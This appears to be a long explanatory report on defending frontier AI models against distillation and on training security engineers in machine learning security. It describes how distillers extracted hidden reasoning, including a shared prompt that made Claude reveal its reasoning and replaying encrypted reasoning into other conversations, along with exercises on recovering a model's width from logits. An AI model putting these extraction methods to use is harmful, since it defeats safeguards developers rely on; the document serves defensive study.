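The usual way to stop someone from taking too much is to limit how many requests each account can make. Dividing the reported totals by the number of accounts shows why this doesn't work well against distillation:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
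| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The February campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over 60 days, 670 exchanges would be about 11 a day, which is light use for a programmer. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges in total, the companies would have needed 160,000 accounts to collect the same amount of data, and the limit would have driven away many paying customers. Getting more accounts doesn't seem very difficult, since one proxy network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

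These are averages, and some accounts must have been much busier. Alibaba's traffic reached almost 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If all of them were active, they averaged at most about 860 requests each that day. A daily limit might have caught accounts like these, but the operators could have responded by opening more.

### Finding the customer behind the accounts

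Developers therefore have to work out which accounts belong together. They can link any two accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card, a server address or a long passage in their prompts. They can then group accounts that have enough links and treat each group as one customer.

Suppose 500 accounts each send 30 requests a day, and each request asks for a rigorous data analysis with all the reasoning explained. Any one of these requests is reasonable by itself. Once the developer links the accounts, it sees a single customer sending 15,000 variations of the same request every day, all on a narrow subject that would be useful for training a model.

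Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and traffic that rose and fell together. The Alibaba accounts were easier to link because, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), they all used the same prompt to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A more careful distiller would reword the prompt for each account, so developers also have to compare the structure and subject of requests.

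Large honest customers can look much like customers who are distilling a model. An insurer that summarises 50,000 claims every night sends nearly identical prompts on one subject, at the same time and from the same servers, and pays for them all with one payment method. Popular coding tools send the same instructions with every request from thousands of people. Hundreds of students at a university may share one network address. None of these signals proves much by itself. False names and frequently replaced accounts are better evidence, because an insurer has no reason to use them.

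Some distillation traffic contains nothing suspicious. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers while they thought they were using Kimi. Real people wrote these requests, so the subject matter would have been as varied as in ordinary traffic. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar. Tom's Hardware reports that distillers also buy records of other people's conversations. In that case, the developer has no suspicious accounts to find.

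Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests is an attempt to extract reasoning, and that a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 990 attempts and about 10,000 honest requests, so only 9% of the blocked requests would be attacks. That error rate may be acceptable for refusing a single request, but a block alone is a poor reason to ban an account. Security staff will recognise this problem from intrusion detection.

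### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tried to keep the full chain of thought from customers. But an application often has to continue a long task over several requests, and the model then needs its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's API gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request. The customer can't read the copy, and OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

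Distillers found a way to get encrypted reasoning in plain text without breaking the encryption. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how they put the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. Independent researchers did the same with models from all three companies, giving a leading model's reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which copied it out in plain text. The same attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the flaw and the companies acknowledged it.

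This is a replay attack. The encryption protected the contents but didn't ensure that they were used only in the right conversation. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that, for OpenAI's newest models, the API now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anyone edits the earlier messages. Older models with weaker protection can't read the newest models' reasoning. Anthropic has introduced similar restrictions, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic also uses trained filters to recognise requests meant to extract reasoning.

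OpenAI tested its new defences with six models acting as attackers, which adapted their methods to the responses. The attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At 0.2%, an attacker would still succeed about once in 500 attempts, so limits on repeated attempts remain important.

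Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's measures have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. This early estimate measures extracted reasoning on Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't show how much distillers still learn from ordinary answers or get from other providers. Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. According to Infobae, Zhipu first targeted Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too difficult and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

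Hiding the reasoning, the companies' main defence, may also achieve less than these percentages suggest. OpenAI, which has an interest in this defence working, trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning. The other saw what customers see, which was the answers, summaries of the reasoning and the use of tools. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the other copy did better.

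Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers, who can't read the full reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong. Some developers had to change their software because Anthropic restricted edits to earlier parts of a conversation, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive. The company claims a false positive rate below 0.1%, but it may still charge honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake. Anthropic has also lost business by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

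### Making the answers worse

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that a student learns less from them. The developer could give a plausible answer containing a mistake, or leave out a useful step. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a more systematic method called antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that the teacher might well have written anyway but that would make a student worse if it trained on them. In their experiments, students learned much less from reasoning generated this way, but strengthening the effect also reduced the teacher's accuracy.

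Distillers can test the data before they use it. The agencies warn that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to evaluate the quality of answers and detect countermeasures. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems can run the code and throw away whatever fails.

Deliberately giving worse answers to flagged requests could harm honest users much more than blocking those requests. Customers know when a request is refused and can complain, but they may put a subtly worse answer into a medical report or a bank's software without noticing. If 91% of flagged requests were honest, as in the example above, most of the worse answers would go to honest users. A developer should require much stronger evidence to worsen an answer than to refuse a request, and probably shouldn't use this method at all where mistakes are dangerous.

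### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark may help to prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into halves, then slightly raises the logits of one half. The division changes with every token, so readers don't notice a pattern. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves. If the developer counts 130, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 10,000.

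A student that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Sander and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). With access to the student's weights, they could detect the training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Many of the accused Chinese companies publish their weights, which would make such a test easier.

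A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers. A positive result also doesn't show how the text got into the training data, because honest customers often publish chatbot answers on the web, and a company that collects web pages will collect those too. To connect a student with a particular campaign, the developer could give a suspected group of accounts its own watermark key, or an unusual but harmless answer to an obscure question. If the student later reproduced that answer, and nobody had published it, that would be fairly strong evidence. The pattern in the logits that can identify stolen weights doesn't help detect distillation, because a student has its own last layer.

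### Checking who the customers are

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to create fraudulent accounts. Identity checks make each account more expensive, but a distiller may be able to afford the extra cost. If a verified account cost $20 on the black market, 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

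The checks have to cover cloud companies and resellers too, because a distiller will use whichever seller has the weakest checks. Stricter checks also exclude some honest people, such as a student without the right documents, and require everyone else to hand over more personal information. Banning distillers' accounts quickly may be more effective than trying to keep them all out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and shares what it learns with other developers. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Both figures also show that distillers can easily get new accounts.

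### How much ability does the student gain?

The best-known sceptical study is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. People who compared the answers thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT. But the students hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training data. These models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge of facts. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help far more than further imitation.

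Later results have been much more favourable to distillation, at least for reasoning. DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model (2025) compared two trained copies of the same base model, which had 32 billion weights. One copy learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the other learned through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the distilled copy scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had unrestricted access to R1's reasoning.

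The two studies are compatible. The 2023 students were small and mostly imitated short answers on all kinds of subjects. DeepSeek's student was larger, had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and was tested on the kind of problem it had trained on. Distillation seems to work well for teaching a capable model to use knowledge it already has, but poorly for adding knowledge it lacks. This is consistent with the campaigns' focus on coding, reasoning and tool use.

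The amount of data also suggests that a company with Alibaba's exchanges would still have to pretrain a good base model. If the 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 151 billion tokens. That is nearly half as much as the developers of the largest K2 model used for fine-tuning, but only 1% of what they used for pretraining.

How much the accused companies gained is therefore uncertain. Chinese models have come close to American ones on combined benchmarks, but SCSP acknowledges that this doesn't show distillation was the cause, since Chinese engineers have made advances of their own. The best test would be to train the same model again without Claude's answers and compare the two. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

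### Theft or a broken contract?

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, states that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. In February, Anthropic complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against them by the following day.

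American companies have similar disputes with one another. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for an alleged breach of contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The dispute was over contract terms rather than theft. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing products, and OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models.

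US officials have used stronger language about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into theft of intellectual property. His wording doesn't specify where that line is. In talks the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments.

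Critics also accuse the American companies of double standards, because the companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't justify false identities or help a security team decide which accounts to block.

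The team can describe such an incident accurately without settling the argument. It can say that somebody used false accounts to obtain answers and trained a model on them, which the terms of service didn't allow, and that the weights never left the company's servers.

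## How quickly can these gaps be closed?

An engineer investigating a distillation campaign can learn in an afternoon what a chain of thought is and why a rival would want it. Judging whether a new API feature would make distillation easier takes more knowledge, and inventing a better way to detect distillation takes more still. The time needed therefore depends on what the engineer's job requires. Most jobs fall into one of three levels:

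| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Follow a technical discussion between researchers and notice when it affects security |
| Review | Examine an unfamiliar training or serving pipeline and find its main weaknesses without help from a machine learning colleague |
| Research | Discover something new about the security of models and support it with an experiment that others can repeat |

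Suppose a researcher mentions that her team will archive 4-bit weights instead of full checkpoints. Someone at the conversation level would realise that this shrinks each archived copy of the invented 400-billion-weight model from 4.8 TB to 200 GB, and that a thief would no longer have to compress it. A reviewer would have found the archive without anyone mentioning it.

### Easy to learn, but few people have learned it

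80,000 Hours argues in *AI security*, its 2026 career review of the field, that most people will find it much easier to pick up the AI context than to build enough security skill. It describes the AI knowledge as mostly conceptual and thinks newcomers can teach themselves or learn on the job. It says a basic understanding of AI systems is helpful but "emphatically not required". However, it also says people with both security skills and AI expertise are relatively rare, even inside frontier AI companies.

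These claims differ partly because they are about different amounts of knowledge. The "context" that is easy to acquire is roughly the conversation level. The people in shortest supply have deep security experience and "a real understanding of how modern ML systems work", which is closer to the review or research level.

A skill can also be scarce because few people have tried to learn it. Suppose 5,000 security engineers are good enough for a frontier developer, and any of them could learn to review a training pipeline in six months. If only one in 50 has done so, companies will compete for 100 people. Much of the practice also takes place inside a few companies, so many people can get it only after one of those companies hires them.

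80,000 Hours wants more people to enter this field, so it has a reason to make entry sound easy. It tells experienced readers to apply for jobs right away, runs a job board and offers individual advice. Its claim about learning is a judgement that isn't based on measured learning times. But several of the job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI require no machine learning, which is consistent with that claim.

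### Accounts from people in the field

The AI Red Team at NVIDIA (2023), whose members came from the security community, described a two-day course it taught to security professionals at Black Hat, a large security conference. The course started with NumPy, Python's standard library for grids of numbers, and ended with attacks on large language models. In between, it covered poisoning, model extraction and several other attacks, with more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. If each day lasted eight hours, the class had an average of at most 48 minutes per notebook, including lectures. "It was a lot," the team wrote, and attendees took the material home to continue at their own pace.

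The team found that most attendees were just beginning to learn about machine learning security. That was in 2023, and people who sign up for an introductory course are likely to be beginners. The account also advertised the next course. Still, the teachers had made the transition themselves, and they evidently didn't think two days was enough.

In *AI Security Interviews*, another practitioner, Lucas, recommends learning by building. He suggests deploying a chatbot that looks things up in documents, then an image classifier, and thinking about how to improve both, even if they work badly. A candidate with a security background but little machine learning to show could enter competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model.

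An interviewer once asked Lucas about PyTorch's data loaders, which read training examples, shuffle them and group them into batches. He thought it was a great question because a candidate can start with how training works and go on to how an attacker might poison the data. A candidate at the conversation level would know what a data loader is, while a reviewer would ask who can write to the folder it reads from.

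He also advises employers to hire for whichever skill their team lacks and teach the other. A company with strong machine learning staff can risk hiring a security expert who knows little about models, while a security company might do the opposite. This differs slightly from 80,000 Hours' view that security is the harder half to learn. In Lucas's view, what a newcomer can learn quickly depends partly on who can teach it. An AI developer has many people who can explain training, so both arguments favour hiring the security expert there.

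### What the courses cover

Courses relevant to this transition vary greatly in length, and some of the longest are for other kinds of student. Antisyphon Training's *AI for Cybersecurity Professionals* and SANS Institute's *SEC545* are for working security staff. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* and *Applications Open* are two versions of the call for applications to a week-long course held in April 2026. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) describes an earlier London course from the same organisers, which taught security to people who already knew machine learning. *ARENA 9.0* (2026) and *Announcing TARA* describe machine learning courses for people who want to work on AI safety, and the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* (2026) is a summer programme for researchers.

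| Course | Length | Intended students | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisyphon Training | 16 hours | Security professionals | History, statistical methods, neural networks, language models |
| SANS Institute | 5 days in class or 30 hours alone | Security staff who know Linux, Git, containers and the basics of Amazon's cloud | 20 practical exercises, on subjects from prompt injection to malicious model files |
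| *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* | 7 days plus preparation | People with at least five years in security, with no machine learning required | Backdoors, model extraction, GPU isolation, weight security, data centres |
| *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* | 4 weeks | People who know machine learning and are new to security | Cryptography, networks, AI infrastructure, attacks on models, a project |
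| *ARENA 9.0* | 4 or 5 weeks | People who want to do technical work on AI safety | Machine learning engineering, with an optional first week on neural networks |
| *Announcing TARA* | 14 Saturdays | People with full-time jobs or studies | ARENA's material and a project |
| University of Warwick | 8 weeks | Researchers | Research on AI security and safety |

The bootcamp's organisers allowed four weeks to teach security to machine learning people, and one week plus preparation to teach machine learning to security people. That fits 80,000 Hours' claim that AI context is the easier half. But the two sources aren't fully independent, because 80,000 Hours thanks the bootcamp's security lead, Nitzan Shulman, for help with its review. The courses also had different aims. The London course set aside its last week for a project, while the Singapore syllabus covered backdoors, model extraction, watermarks,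 data security and attacks on image models in a single day. An eight-hour day would allow about an hour and a half for each topic.

The SANS course mostly concerns applications built on somebody else's model. Students attack and defend databases that a chatbot searches, tools that agents use, and software that schedules data processing. The fourth of its five sections is the most relevant to a company that trains its own models, since it covers training, pickle files, model signing and backdoors. The syllabus has no session on model extraction or distillation, so a student could do well on the course and still not know why an API that returns probabilities needs a security review.

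ARENA goes much further into how models work. According to *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), the previous course had an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on transformers (the design behind today's language models) and their inner workings, reinforcement learning, and evaluation, and ended with a project. At 40 hours a week, the five weeks would total 200 hours. TARA's fourteen eight-hour Saturdays would total only 112, so its students must either cover less or study at home. Neither course is about security, and a reviewer doesn't need everything on the syllabus.

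These course lengths don't show what people can do after a course. SANS students can take a certification exam, and passing it is some evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show that someone can examine an unfamiliar pipeline alone.

### A programmer who took six weeks

Daniel Ziegler was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning when he began preparing for a job on OpenAI's safety team. He spent about six full-time weeks studying reinforcement learning with a housemate, according to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). His case gives some idea of how quickly a good engineer can learn to build models, although he came from software rather than security.

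They read 20 to 30 papers and spent about two hours on each, including discussion. That is 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of the 240 hours in six ordinary working weeks. They also wrote several of the algorithms themselves, spending 2 to 10 days on each, much of it finding bugs. Afterwards Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into working code, and OpenAI hired him.

The same guide estimates that learning to implement and debug machine learning algorithms takes at least 200 hours of focused work once someone knows the basics. Ziegler's six weeks are consistent with that, but he is one successful example in a guide that encouraged others to follow him. Dario Amodei, who led the team he wanted to join, advised him on what to study. Ziegler later said he should have spent a little more time on concepts and mathematics.

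A security engineer could need less time than Ziegler did, or more. Most of Ziegler's effort went into building a reinforcement learning algorithm from a paper, which reviewing a pipeline doesn't require. But some security staff read code far more often than they write it, and they would need extra time to get a training program running.

### Studying with an AI assistant

Unlike Ziegler, people learning this material today can ask a chatbot for help at every step, but it isn't obvious that this makes them learn faster. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment on a similar problem. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and had them learn it.

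Half of the participants could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Everybody had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. The participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's main ideas, could read code that used it, and could find bugs.

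The group with the assistant averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the higher score as 67% in the text of its summary and about 65% in the chart. If the assistant had made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 100 experiments. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily have been due to chance.

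The largest difference was in finding bugs. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
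| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without an assistant. These groups were tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the most curious people may have asked the best questions and would have scored well anyway.

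Experience didn't seem to protect people. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and participants without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience. But the quiz came immediately after a short task that people had tried to finish quickly, so it doesn't show what happens to an engineer who studies for several weeks and wants to understand the subject.

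Other research suggests that the design of the assistant matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI help could improve people's immediate work but leave their later unaided ability the same or worse. The results varied a good deal with how the researchers designed the interaction. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained more from a system built for teaching than from an ordinary assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 1.05, so the benefit could be small or large. The system's advantage over a model acting as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

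A sensible way to study is to ask an AI assistant for explanations, but write the important code oneself and try to fix an error before asking about it. Security staff should be particularly wary of letting an assistant do all the debugging, because finding out why something fails is a large part of their job.

### Five exercises, with estimated times

None of these courses or studies measured how long an experienced security engineer takes to reach any of the three levels, so the estimates below are informed guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two. They assume the learner has several years in security, reasonable Python, little memory of university mathematics, and a colleague who can answer questions once a week. They include reading and failed attempts, but not time the learner spends on other things while a model trains.

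| Gap | Exercise that shows the skill | Estimate | What changes the time most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights and checkpoints exist | Train a small model and account for every byte of its checkpoint | 20–30 hours | This includes learning how training works. |
| Model files that run code | Read the instructions in a harmless pickle | 4–8 hours | People who have analysed malware will be quick. |
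| Models and data from outside | Trace one downloaded model to its publisher | 6–12 hours | Some publishers document their work much better than others. |
| What queries reveal about weights | Recover the width of a model running on one's own computer | 10–20 hours | Linear algebra |
| Distillation | Distil a small open model | 40–60 hours | The first few training runs usually go wrong. |

Karpathy's model that makes up first names is a good subject for the checkpoint exercise because it is small, with only 4,192 weights in nine grids. If the learner rebuilds it in PyTorch and trains it with Adam at four bytes per number, the checkpoint should contain 16,768 bytes of weights, 33,536 bytes of running averages and 36 bytes of step counters (one for each grid), for a total of 50,340 bytes. The file will be several kilobytes larger because it also contains the pickle, padding and the archive's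 own index, which the learner has to find.

A colleague can then ask the learner what the size would be with an optimizer that keeps one number per weight instead of two. The answer is 16,768 bytes less. The colleague can also ask the learner to save one row of a grid and explain the size of the file. PyTorch saves the whole grid unless the programmer copies the row first, so a file that seems to contain a few harmless numbers may contain many more weights. A learner who can explain these sizes for 4,192 weights can do the same arithmetic for 400 billion.

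The pickle exercise uses `pickletools`, which comes with Python and lists a file's instructions without running them. The learner saves a short list or dictionary as a pickle, writes down the stack after each instruction and predicts the result. The learner then does the same for the pickle inside the checkpoint from the first exercise and explains why it needs each function it names. Newer pickles often use the STACK_GLOBAL instruction, which takes the function's name from the stack, so a reviewer who only looks for names next to GLOBAL will miss some.

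Tracing where a model came from mostly uses skills that security staff already have. A quantized copy made by a stranger teaches the most. The learner records the exact version and the hash of every file, finds out who converted it, and checks whether the original developer's website links to the account that published the original. The written record should also list the base model, datasets, template and code, and note what outsiders could not verify, which nearly always includes something, usually the training data. Someone else should be able to use the record to download the same files and get the same hashes.

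The learner can recover a model's width by running GPT-2 Small on a laptop and collecting the logits for 1,000 different prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so at four bytes per logit the table takes up about 200 MB. The table's singular values should drop close to position 768, the model's true width. An answer of 757 is also acceptable, since Carlini and colleagues got the same. With only 500 prompts the drop wouldn't appear, because a table with 500 columns can't have a rank above 500. Working out why the method fails in that case is a good test of understanding.

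Distillation takes longest because it involves training runs. Different sizes of GPT-2 use the same tokenizer, so a large one can teach a small one token by token. The learner trains three copies of the small model for the same number of steps, one on ordinary text, one on text the teacher wrote, and one on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Storing all the probabilities for a million tokens would take about 100 GB at two bytes each, so the learner will have to store only the highest ones or calculate the probabilities during training. Finally, the learner compares the copies on text that none of them trained on and reports how much the teacher contributed.

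An AI assistant could probably complete all five exercises alone, so a finished program is little evidence that the learner understands it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. The best test of understanding is a ten-minute conversation in which a colleague changes one detail and the learner predicts, without an assistant, what will happen.

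### From exercises to the three levels

The five exercises take 80 to 130 hours in total, which is two to three and a quarter weeks of full-time study or four to six months at five hours a week. That is less than the 200 hours that 80,000 Hours recommended for engineers who wanted to build machine learning systems, but it seems about right for people who only need to examine them.

Reaching the conversation level probably takes 20 to 40 hours. The checkpoint and pickle exercises would cover most of it, and a short course might work as well for someone who prefers a classroom. People who join a company at this level will still miss things in meetings for a while, but they will know what questions to ask.

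Someone who has done all five exercises should be able to review a pipeline built from standard tools. They would then need perhaps two or three more months to learn their employer's own systems. Staff who start with no knowledge of machine learning could therefore be doing reviews alone three to six months after joining, if their manager sets aside some time for study. If they can study only between incidents, it could easily take a year.

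The time needed to learn to do original research varies widely by subject. The researchers who took over abandoned account names on Hugging Face used methods any web security specialist would recognise, and someone with that background might find a similar flaw within weeks of learning how model hubs work. Inventing a new attack on a model's weights, or a detector for backdoors, requires mathematics and experience running experiments. Learning these skills seems realistic in one or two years of mostly full-time work, though some good security engineers will never reach that level or want to. Ziegler's six weeks prepared him to join a research team as an engineer, which requires much less than leading a new project.

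### What has to wait until the first day

No outside course can teach a company's own pipeline. A newcomer has to find out which programs copy the weights, how often training writes a checkpoint, which researchers keep old branches, and what traffic between clusters normally looks like. Some exceptions to the official rules will not be written down. The team at NVIDIA calls working knowledge of an organisation's systems a prerequisite for meaningful defences.

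A newcomer can turn this into a sixth exercise by choosing one recent training run and listing every place where its weights have been, from the first checkpoint to the current service. Researchers can then correct the list. This would probably take two or three weeks of part-time work, much of it spent waiting for replies, and the security team would find the corrected list useful. The exercise also introduces the newcomer to researchers before an incident or an argument about access.

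Some of what people learn will soon be out of date. An earlier SANS Institute brochure, *GenAI and LLMs Application Security*, describes SEC545 as a one-day course. The course later grew to three days and then to five, with new exercises on agents and training pipelines. Ziegler practised with TensorFlow in 2018, and most researchers have since moved to PyTorch. Test results for scanners, the features of particular APIs and the defences of particular models may change within a few months, so staff should recheck them before relying on them.

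The underlying mechanisms change much more slowly than specific attacks. Pickle could already call functions more than 20 years ago, and a four-byte number will still take four bytes in the next model. The 2024 recipe for extracting a model's last layer soon went out of date, but an engineer who understood why it worked could have judged whether each API change really prevented the extraction.
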